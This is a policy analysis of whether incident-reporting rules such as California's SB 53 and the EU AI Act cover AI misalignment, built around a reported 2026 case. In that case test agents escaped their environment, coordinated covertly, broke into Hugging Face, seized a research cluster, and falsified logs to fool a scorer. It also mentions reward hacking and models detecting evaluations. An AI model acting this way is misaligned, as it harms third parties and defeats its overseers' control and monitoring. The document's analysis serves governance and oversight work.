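# Using governance built for AI misuse and accidents against misalignment

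## What misuse, accident and misalignment mean, and what governments have built

AI governance consists of the laws, public agencies and company procedures that limit the harm AI systems do. The part that covers the most capable systems dates mostly from 2023 or later. It developed in response to concerns about misuse, in which people use AI for harmful purposes, and accidents, in which AI products fail and hurt someone. A third concern is misalignment, in which a system acts against the intentions of its developers and users. Until recently, misalignment was largely confined to theory and laboratory experiments. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) analyses 18 incidents, most of them from the summer of 2026, in which AI systems under training or testing broke the limits their operators had set, in several cases reaching the computers of outside organisations. Governments now have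 to decide whether institutions designed for misuse and accidents can also deal with misalignment.

### Three kinds of trouble

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a harmful purpose. A fraudster who has a chatbot write a convincing letter from a bank is misusing it, even if the chatbot is working perfectly. An accident is harm caused by a fault or careless deployment when the user has no harmful purpose. For example, a hospital's scheduling system might confuse two date formats and cancel forty dialysis appointments. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a programmer might ask a system to repair software until it passes its tests, and the system might rewrite the tests so that anything passes, then report that the repair is complete.

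The line between accident and misalignment is harder to draw, because nobody intended the outcome in either case. Roughly, an accident is a system failing at its job, as the scheduling system does, and misalignment is a system succeeding at something nobody asked for, as the programmer's does. Specialists draw the line differently. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for handling severe risks, sort harms by who has bad intent: the user in misuse, the AI in misalignment, and nobody in a mistake. They count a harm as misalignment only if the system knowingly went against its developer, though they define "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias the system absorbed in training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at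 Bletchley Park, discuss misalignment under the heading of malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability.

None of this requires a view on whether machines have minds. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who borrow their tools from criminology, separate evidence that a system acted from evidence about why it acted. An agency would benefit from doing the same, because logs can often establish that a system acted but may never establish why. Misalignment evidence therefore means any observation that suggests a system is misaligned, whether or not it involves harm.

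An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, browsing the web, sending messages or handing jobs to other agents, with little human direction between steps. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its operator's limits and the operator fails to direct or stop it. Many experts reserve the phrase for something worse, as Bengio and colleagues do when they use it to mean that nobody has a clear path to regaining control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition and proposed three degrees: deviations that are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control that does great damage and takes great effort to contain, and a "strict" form that is permanent, such as human extinction. The broad definition above is more useful to a public agency because it includes the cases that leave time to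 act.

An event can also fit two of these categories at once. Suppose a retailer tells an agent to collect a competitor's prices. The competitor's website blocks automated visitors, so the agent finds a leaked password online and logs in to the competitor's servers. The break-in is misalignment because the retailer asked for nothing illegal. If the retailer's engineers gave the agent open internet access and set no limits, it is also an accident caused by careless deployment. The competitor's security staff see a stranger using a stolen password, which looks to them exactly like misuse. A cybercrime unit, a consumer agency and an AI regulator could each claim the case, or each leave it to the others.

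The example is partly real. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that an independent laboratory found agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks had begun probing public data providers for security holes when normal retrieval failed. In July 2026, agents built on an internal OpenAI model broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shah and colleagues describe a different mixed case, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They expect this case to require remedies for both misalignment and misuse. That is reasonable engineering advice, but it is harder to follow when different government departments are responsible for the remedies.

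### Why evidence of misalignment is awkward

In October 2026, three US agencies (the standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Cybersecurity staff are used to looking for an intruder who has targeted a computer system, but in a control incident the AI system is the source, so there may be no attacker to trace and no user account to close. The definition excludes agents that an outsider has hijacked, for instance with instructions hidden in a web page. An investigator may therefore have to find out whether anyone instructed the agent before knowing which kind of incident it is.

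The evidence can also appear in the laboratory, long before anyone sells the product. The October guidance covers development and evaluation as well as use. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, signs appear only in research settings or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in products, Level 3 covers repeated ones, and measurable harm enters the scale only at Level 4. An agency that waits for harm has therefore missed most of the warning signs. To get the Level 1 evidence, it usually has to go to the developer, who runs the experiments and keeps the records.

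Misalignment may also never result in harm. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, ran 122 tests on agents that had deliberately been given internet access. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, and in one case created fake identities to persuade a real maintainer of open-source software to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, but the attempt is nearly as bad a sign about the system as success would have been.

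Most official definitions of an AI incident would miss misaligned behaviour that has caused no harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" for actual harms and "hazard" for potential ones. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation by Raunak and Cihon from May 2026, offers a working definition under which misuse or malfunction counts as an incident once it has caused harm. Its examples of malfunction include reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in how people score its work, even though reward hacking often harms nobody. Public incident databases would miss such behaviour too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters that an event must pass to reach such a database, and the first requires that a harm occurs and that someone can detect it.

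The language had changed substantively by October, five months later. Under the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, an event can count as a control incident without harming an outsider. It also adds the "near-miss", an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance is voluntary, so developers can ignore it without breaking the law.

The biggest problem for a testing body may be that a system can behave differently during a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether records of AI conversations came from tests or from real use. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the leading commercial models also scored well above chance. These scores measure only whether a model can recognise a test, which it can do without changing its behaviour. The evidence on whether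 models notice tests without being prompted is less complete. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.7, which mentioned being evaluated in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment test. That figure excludes any cases where the model recognised the test without saying so.

Even so, models' awareness of being tested already affects testing in practice. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. Disguising tests better would help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to AI, so the task itself is a clue that the model is being tested. Most product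 testing assumes that a product, such as a car, does not behave differently because it is being tested.

### The machinery

Governments have unevenly built four kinds of governance arrangements that might be relevant to misuse, accidents and misalignment. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

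Incident reporting is the oldest of the four ideas, with models in aviation, medicines and data protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body, describes it as a formal notice of a qualifying incident, sent to a designated authority within a set time and usually one way, from company to government. Lawmakers designed such duties for products that injure people and for security failures, where it is clear that an incident has occurred and the dispute is over who must be told. With AI, what counts as an incident is still disputed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations differ in how they define, monitor and report incidents.

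Testing institutes are government teams of technical staff who examine advanced models, often before release and usually by agreement with the developer. Britain set up the body that is now AISI in 2023, and the United States created a counterpart within NIST. They were founded to address more than misuse, and the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park named issues of control alongside misuse and cybersecurity. But they spent much of their early testing on whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network.

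Cloud customer checks come from banking. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a provider to verify who its customers are, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed one for foreign clients of cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The proposal was meant to stop hostile states and criminals from renting enough chips to launch attacks or train a dangerous model. A misaligned agent working inside a verified company's account would pass every such check. The rule would help only if an agent tried to rent servers for itself under an invented name. The agents in AISI's July tests did invent identities, though for another purpose.

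Evaluation capacity is the wider supply of tests, specialists and private evaluators that both institutes and developers use. Much of it consists of capability tests, which measure what a model can do when somebody pushes it. Shah and colleagues explain the reasoning behind these tests: if a developer's own experts try hard to cause harm with a model and fail, an outsider will probably fail too, so no further safeguards against misuse are necessary. Misalignment also calls for propensity tests, which measure what a model tends to do when nobody tells it to. Capability tests still have some value for misalignment, because a model that cannot break into a server on request is unlikely to do it unasked. But if a model is able to break in, a capability test indicates little more about whether it will do so unasked.

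### Lock-in and the head start

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make later changes harder. A country that has built its railways to one gauge will keep building to that gauge, even if engineers come to prefer another. Mission lock-in is path dependence inside an institution, where staff, budget and measures of success stay tied to the founding problem. A testing team that hired biologists to study weapons risk will keep finding reasons to study biology, and will have trouble explaining to its minister why it now needs people who study deception in software. The scaffolding effect makes change easier, because existing staff, powers, channels and trust provide a head start on a new problem.

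The American response to the summer of 2026 shows how existing cybersecurity governance can both help and limit work on misalignment. NIST, NSA and CISA issued guidance by mid-October, partly because they could build on NIST's cybersecurity framework. Many of the practices carry its reference codes. Limiting what an agent can reach and preserving evidence after an incident are old security habits, and they work on an agent much as they do on an untrustworthy employee. But a cybersecurity approach can also miss things. According to the guidance, a control incident might involve unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders or physical machinery, which a network security team would not normally monitor. Yet NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced in November that future work would include updating the agency's cybersecurity incident guidelines ("SI" stands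 for super intelligence, NIST's term for advanced AI). NIST also plans to explore new resources for model developers, so the direction is not yet settled.

Five questions help to tell which force is stronger in a given institution.

1. What sets it in motion? An injury, a complaint, a stolen password and a strange line in a laboratory log are very different triggers, and misalignment may supply only the last.
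2. Where can it look? Some bodies see only products on the market. Others can see training and internal testing, by right or by the developer's permission.
3. What can its staff judge? *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists, among the ways oversight can fail, an overseer who sees a system's behaviour accurately but whose idea of a threat does not include the harm in question. A fraud investigator with a complete agent log could be in just that position.
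4. What can it compel? Demanding documents is one power, and halting a training run is quite another. The Frontier Model Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report can stand in for the capacity to respond.
5. What is it rewarded for? An agency that justifies its budget by attacks stopped or fines collected gains little from a laboratory finding that hurt nobody, however alarming the finding is.

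## California's incident reporting law and the Hugging Face attack

In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face. State officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report.

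### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws on its own. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the company launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed.

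On July 8 some of the stuck agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service, and then a way onto the internet. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted clues about the software that scored the test, so that they could pass off a cheat as an honest solution. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and carried on, but some refused. The effort gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scoring software did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

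According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data and some credentials. Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which Dubach relays in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, covers about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13. According to that reconstruction, the agents entered production systems on July 11, and the company cut off their access two days later.

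An internal team at OpenAI saw the earliest signs in late May, when agents in training were already using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Staff who handled a related outage on July 4 and 5 did not understand what this meant. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the old message board, and testing resumed. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16, seven weeks after OpenAI saw the first signs but before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, when agents had already turned back to the company's network and were taking administrator control of a research cluster. Staff connected the two events on July 20, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. OpenAI now estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security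 team more than a day before the breach.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI. Under terms agreed on July 29, the inquiry covered the period from June 26 to July 13 and addressed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

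The investigators, who took no payment, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, but could not run the main model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the deletions they flag. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied for much of the reading on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

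For a regulator, the exclusions are the bigger limitation. The agreed scope left out the events in training in May and June, the intrusion into OpenAI's network after July 13, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI, who thought the researchers did a good job but had little to say about "OpenAI's organizational failures". A state investigator would probably start by asking what the company knew in May and who decided to carry on, and the public has only OpenAI's answers to those questions.

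### The four parts of the definition

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, even if the model is not on the market. The statute's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. OpenAI therefore could not have avoided reporting just because its research model was unreleased. Whether it had to report the attack depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts.

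One part of the law covers accessing, altering or removing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, if this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported an injury from the July attack, so this part did not apply, regardless of what the agents accessed inside OpenAI's network.

The law also covers harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be engaged in certain listed conduct, which includes carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control. The agents did both, but the damage to Hugging Face was far below these thresholds. A lawyer might argue that any harm from such conduct is enough, since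 the clause sets no minimum for "harm", but the harm must result from a catastrophic risk materialising, and the definition of that risk includes the thresholds.

The definition also includes loss of control of a frontier model, but again only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 does not define loss of control. The July incident would qualify as one on most readings, since the agents acted outside their limits for eleven days before OpenAI began shutting them down. But no one was injured, so OpenAI did not have to report it.

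These are all harm-triggered rules, meaning that the duty to report begins only when a listed harm has occurred. The last part, on deception, is closer to a behaviour-triggered rule, which applies when a system acts in a listed way, whether or not harm follows. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception takes place outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

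It is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had, in which agents had falsified the record of commands they had run. These falsifications were small trials, and when the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer, never a person. OpenAI could argue that the scorer is a measuring device and not part of its controls. But the agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to catch cheating, and checking for cheating is a kind of monitoring. The falsified records also mislead anyone who reads them later.

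On a close reading, the exception for evaluations does not apply. Its phrase "this behavior" refers to the deception, and ExploitGym invited agents to break into the software assigned to them but was not designed to find out whether they would falsify their logs. Mission Local describes the law more loosely, as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", which would exempt almost anything an agent did during a test. The conduct in May and June took place in training, not in an evaluation, but the outside investigators did not examine those months for deception.

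The catastrophic-risk condition is the hardest to meet. The case for reporting is that the agents engaged in two of the kinds of conduct that the statute associates with catastrophe, and OpenAI itself called the event a "warning shot" for the world. But the statute requires the manner of the deception, rather than the attack as a whole, to demonstrate the increased risk. A hundred or so trial falsifications by agents trying to cheat on a test fall far short of 50 deaths. The statute also gives no baseline for measuring an increase. A developer has to make this judgment about itself within 15 days, and could decide in good faith that it has nothing to report.

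### The state's answer

On August 10, 2026, the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which receives the reports, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He was plainly right about death and injury. His answer on deception came before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of falsified logs on August 26.

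A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 was not to have AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, since OES would have trouble finding the reports that mattered if developers had to tell the state each time a criminal stole an employee's password. But in July the intruder was the company's own model, and OpenAI lists four patterns of misalignment among the causes. Calling this a cybersecurity incident groups it with password theft. Under the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026, it would be a control incident.

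Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. If OES receives no report, it cannot easily tell whether nothing happened, an incident fell below the threshold, or a developer ignored the law. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

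### How the definition narrowed

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made the July attack much harder to leave unreported. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed that draft for a hearing on July 16, 2025. By the time the committee took up the bill again on September 11, the bill's sponsors had accepted many changes "to address opposition concerns". One narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm".

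| Part of the definition | Draft of July 2025 | Law as enacted | July 2026 attack under the enacted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorised access, alteration or removal | Only if death or bodily injury results | Not met |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a risk to more than 100 people or of more than $1 billion in damage | The same, with the number of people lowered to 50 | Not met |
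| Loss of control | Causing death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Causing death or bodily injury | Not met |
| Deception of the developer | Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The same, and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Under the July draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control, because the agents took private data and credentials from another company. The phrase "damage to rights in money or property" is untested, but a break-in of this size would probably qualify. The deception clause would also have been easier to satisfy, because only the scorer and the evaluation exception would still have been in dispute.

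Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. A floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) quotes three business groups, which argued that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days, that a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and that companies should have at least 60 days to fix a violation. These are arguments for clear rules and flexible deadlines. A harm trigger is clear because people can usually agree on whether somebody was hurt. They can usually agree on whether somebody lost money too, so clarity does not explain why property damage was dropped from the loss-of-control clause, and the condition that sponsors added to the deception clause made that clause less clear.

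Some evidence suggests that legislators were thinking of products in use. The act's opening findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, and the California Legislature's floor analysis refers to incidents that have occurred through the use of developers' models. But the findings also name loss of control as a danger and mention alerting the authorities to emerging risks. So the drafters had misalignment in mind and still gave most of the reporting duty a trigger better suited to product accidents.

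Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Those definitions determine who must comply. Changing what counts as an incident will take another act of the legislature, which is a simple case of path dependence.

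### Senator Wiener's earlier bill

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo yearly outside audits and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after eight members of Congress from California wrote to him that the concerns behind it were hypothetical. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger" it.

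The bill's text partly supports him. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, its definition of a safety incident included a model autonomously doing something that no user had requested, and critical failures of technical or administrative controls. Both describe the events of July 2026 well, and neither requires an injury. The California Legislature's digest of the bill confirms that developers would have had to report each such incident, and Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* gives the deadline as 72 hours. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, so a report would have been due by July 23.

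But an event was a safety incident under SB 1047 only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", and critical harms were very large. An early version of the bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, set the bar at mass casualties from weapons or at least $500 million in damage. Deciding whether an incident raised that risk takes much the same judgment that makes SB 53's deception clause so uncertain, though it would have been easier under SB 1047 because the whole incident counted as evidence, not only the manner of a deception. The bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so whether it applied would have depended on the cost of OpenAI's research model. Wiener's claim is probably right, but the bill left more room for argument than he suggests.

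The audits might have mattered more than the reporting rule. An auditor would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety procedures, and the Attorney General could have asked for the unredacted findings. OpenAI invited the METR and Redwood investigators in, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards. Legislators added a milder audit requirement, starting in 2030, to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it by September.

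Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna argued that a federal institute should regulate the kind of training that led to the attack.

### OpenAI's request and the bills of December 2026

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier, and quotes one expert who thought the costs of stricter rules could hold back OpenAI's smaller competitors. OpenAI's motives may be mixed, but we can still judge the proposal by what it would cover.

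OpenAI wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The company defines these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" is an improvement, because a failed attack would count. The definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face by July 11 at the latest. But it would have missed the message board in May, the falsified logs, and the seizure of OpenAI's own research cluster, because none of these involved a third party's secrets. A regulator would have learned the most about the model from those incidents, and some of them came weeks before anyone outside OpenAI was at risk. If a duty to report had begun with the behaviour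 that OpenAI staff saw in late May, a 15-day deadline would have expired in the first half of June, roughly a month before the attack.

The legislature has not yet amended SB 53. On December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would revise and rename it. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, which is part of what OpenAI asked for. Mowshowitz (2026), who endorses the bill in *RTFB*, describes evaluators embedded in the companies, stronger enforcement, a lower computing threshold of 10^25 operations, and new sections on critical safety incidents and emergency shutdown. The embedded evaluators would go further than the yearly audits of SB 1047, at least in how close they would be to the work. On the same day, Senator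 Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a more aggressive bill that would limit the computing power companies may devote to AI research. The session that will consider the bills starts on January 4, 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

This is an example of the scaffolding effect. SB 53 had already created a reporting channel, a receiving office and confidentiality rules, so Bauer-Kahan did not have to invent them. Within five months of the attack, she had a bill that builds on all three.

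If the trigger changed so that developers had to report every agent that cheated on a test or reached a forbidden website, OES would receive far more reports than it does now, and most would require no action. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats triage, the sorting of incident information by importance, as one of the choices California must make at the beginning. The Carnegie team expects these early choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years, and it advises California to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks, so a poor sorting rule could spread to other states.

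Applying the advice to the events of July suggests that severity of harm is a bad way to rank reports of misalignment. The May message board had hurt nobody, so it would have ranked last. A better rule would give priority to reports of agents that work around a control, hide what they did, or repeat a behaviour that their developer thought it had fixed. The rebuilt message board of July 8 would have qualified on the last criterion alone.

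### The five questions in California

OES acts on reports, and for now a developer has to send one only after an injury, a catastrophe or a narrow kind of deception. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident, and the office may review these reports. Hugging Face could presumably have used this channel on July 16, but its report would have described an intrusion by an unknown attacker.

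Besides incident reports, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Their published safety frameworks must also address the possibility that a model will circumvent oversight. The summaries are SB 53's best channel for evidence of misalignment, since they are required even when no harm has occurred and they cover models that the public never sees. But the developer makes the assessment and writes the summary, so an internal team's observation in late May could easily be left out of both.

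It is unclear how well the staff can judge incident reports. The California Legislature's analysis expected the new duties to cost OES perhaps a few million dollars a year, which would pay for a small team. Snow works in the Homeland Security Division, whose staff probably know about attacks by people. The office has also recruited Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, so it is gaining some knowledge of frontier AI. But even an expert would have little to work with, because a report need contain only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a note on internal use and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

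The reporting provisions allow OES to review reports and pass them to other authorities, but not to demand logs, interview engineers or stop a test. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for breaking the law, a small sum compared with the revenue of any company subject to the main duties. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be more useful, because it covers what a developer chooses to publish about an incident, even one it had no duty to report. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the attack.

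OES's incentives come from its job of preparing for and responding to emergencies, and an agent that quietly falsifies its logs is not yet an emergency. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the definition of a critical safety incident stays as it is, the summary for a year like 2026 could contain no incidents, and the reporting provisions would not require the office to explain why.

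## Serious-incident reporting under the EU AI Act

California's officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI did report it to the European Commission, the European Union's executive. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents". Like SB 53, it defines these by the resulting harm, but it counts more kinds of harm. The Commission's AI Office can also demand far more from a developer than California's emergency office can. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's rules apply to a model that has never been on the market.

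### The four harms in the Act

Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm.

One kind of serious incident is the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health. This resembles the injury test in SB 53, though the Act's test is broad because it includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. If an agent disabled a hospital's booking system and a patient died waiting for treatment, the death would probably count.

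The Act also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply. Read literally, "irreversible" excludes a blackout that engineers fix within a day. The wording also excludes an agent that gets into a power company's control system and explores it without disrupting anything.

A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident. The obvious example is discrimination, such as software rejecting job applicants because of their ethnic origin. The protection of personal data is also a fundamental right in the EU, so an agent that steals private records could arguably cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. This is probably the most useful part of the definition for addressing misaligned agents.

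Finally, the Act covers serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum amount.

An agent that lies to its developer or escapes from a test has caused a serious incident only if one of these four outcomes follows.

Article 55 applies this definition to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) explains that providers of these models must track serious incidents, document them, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.

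### A scheme designed for products

Article 73, the Act's main reporting scheme, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Providers of these systems must report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on sale are safe. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes this duty as the core of the EU's post-market surveillance system for AI. The Commission's consultation text, reproduced by the German drug industry association Pharma Deutschland in *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, describes reporting as a way to hold providers accountable for the "proper functionality and safety of their products". Similarly, after a medicine goes on sale, drug companies report side effects that their tests missed.

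Post-market surveillance is based on the assumption that testing is safe and that unexpected problems appear once customers use the product. In the summer of 2026, however, they appeared during testing. A product-safety scheme could cover this stage too. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank cep, points out that aviation has independent accident investigators who cover test flights as well as certified aircraft. The AI Act did not adopt this part of the aviation model.

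The reporting scheme has so far been little used for the products it was meant to cover. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) reports that a recent amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems but left in place the AI Office's new powers over general-purpose models. As a result, the first major test of the Act's definition of a serious incident, which was written with products in mind, involved agents that were not for sale.

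### What the Code of Practice adds

"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines in days. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The deadlines for a first report run from the day a developer learns that its model was involved in the incident.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
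| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The five-day category includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which covers both a person stealing the weights and a model copying out its own weights without human help. If a model copied itself to a rented server, its developer would have five days to report it, even if nobody ever ran the copy. SB 53 would require a report of the same event only if someone died or was injured.

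It is less clear that the Act itself would require this report. Article 3 lists four harms, which do not include a cybersecurity breach, and a voluntary code cannot extend that list. A signatory that did not report escaped weights would violate its commitment under the code, but it could argue that it had not broken the law.

The Code also has a lower tier of "near misses", a term that Hennis notes does not appear in the Act. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety plans if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. They do not have to report near misses, so the AI Office may not learn of one even if it leads a developer to change its internal practices.

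Signatories must also collect evidence before anything goes wrong. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that early signs of an incident are often scattered and short-lived, and are easily overwritten before the developer realises they matter. OpenAI's staff lost the agents' first message board this way.

The remaining gap is misaligned behaviour that has no consequences. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* observes that there is no obvious reporting deadline when a model acts in ways nobody intended but does no concrete damage.

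### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack quickly. On July 31, 2026, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed it of their incidents before these became public, according to Reuters (Foo, 2026). If the official was right, the Commission heard within about a day of OpenAI discovering the attack on July 20. The formal report may have come later than this first warning, but a September 18 article in the Brussels news outlet Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, confirms that OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office.

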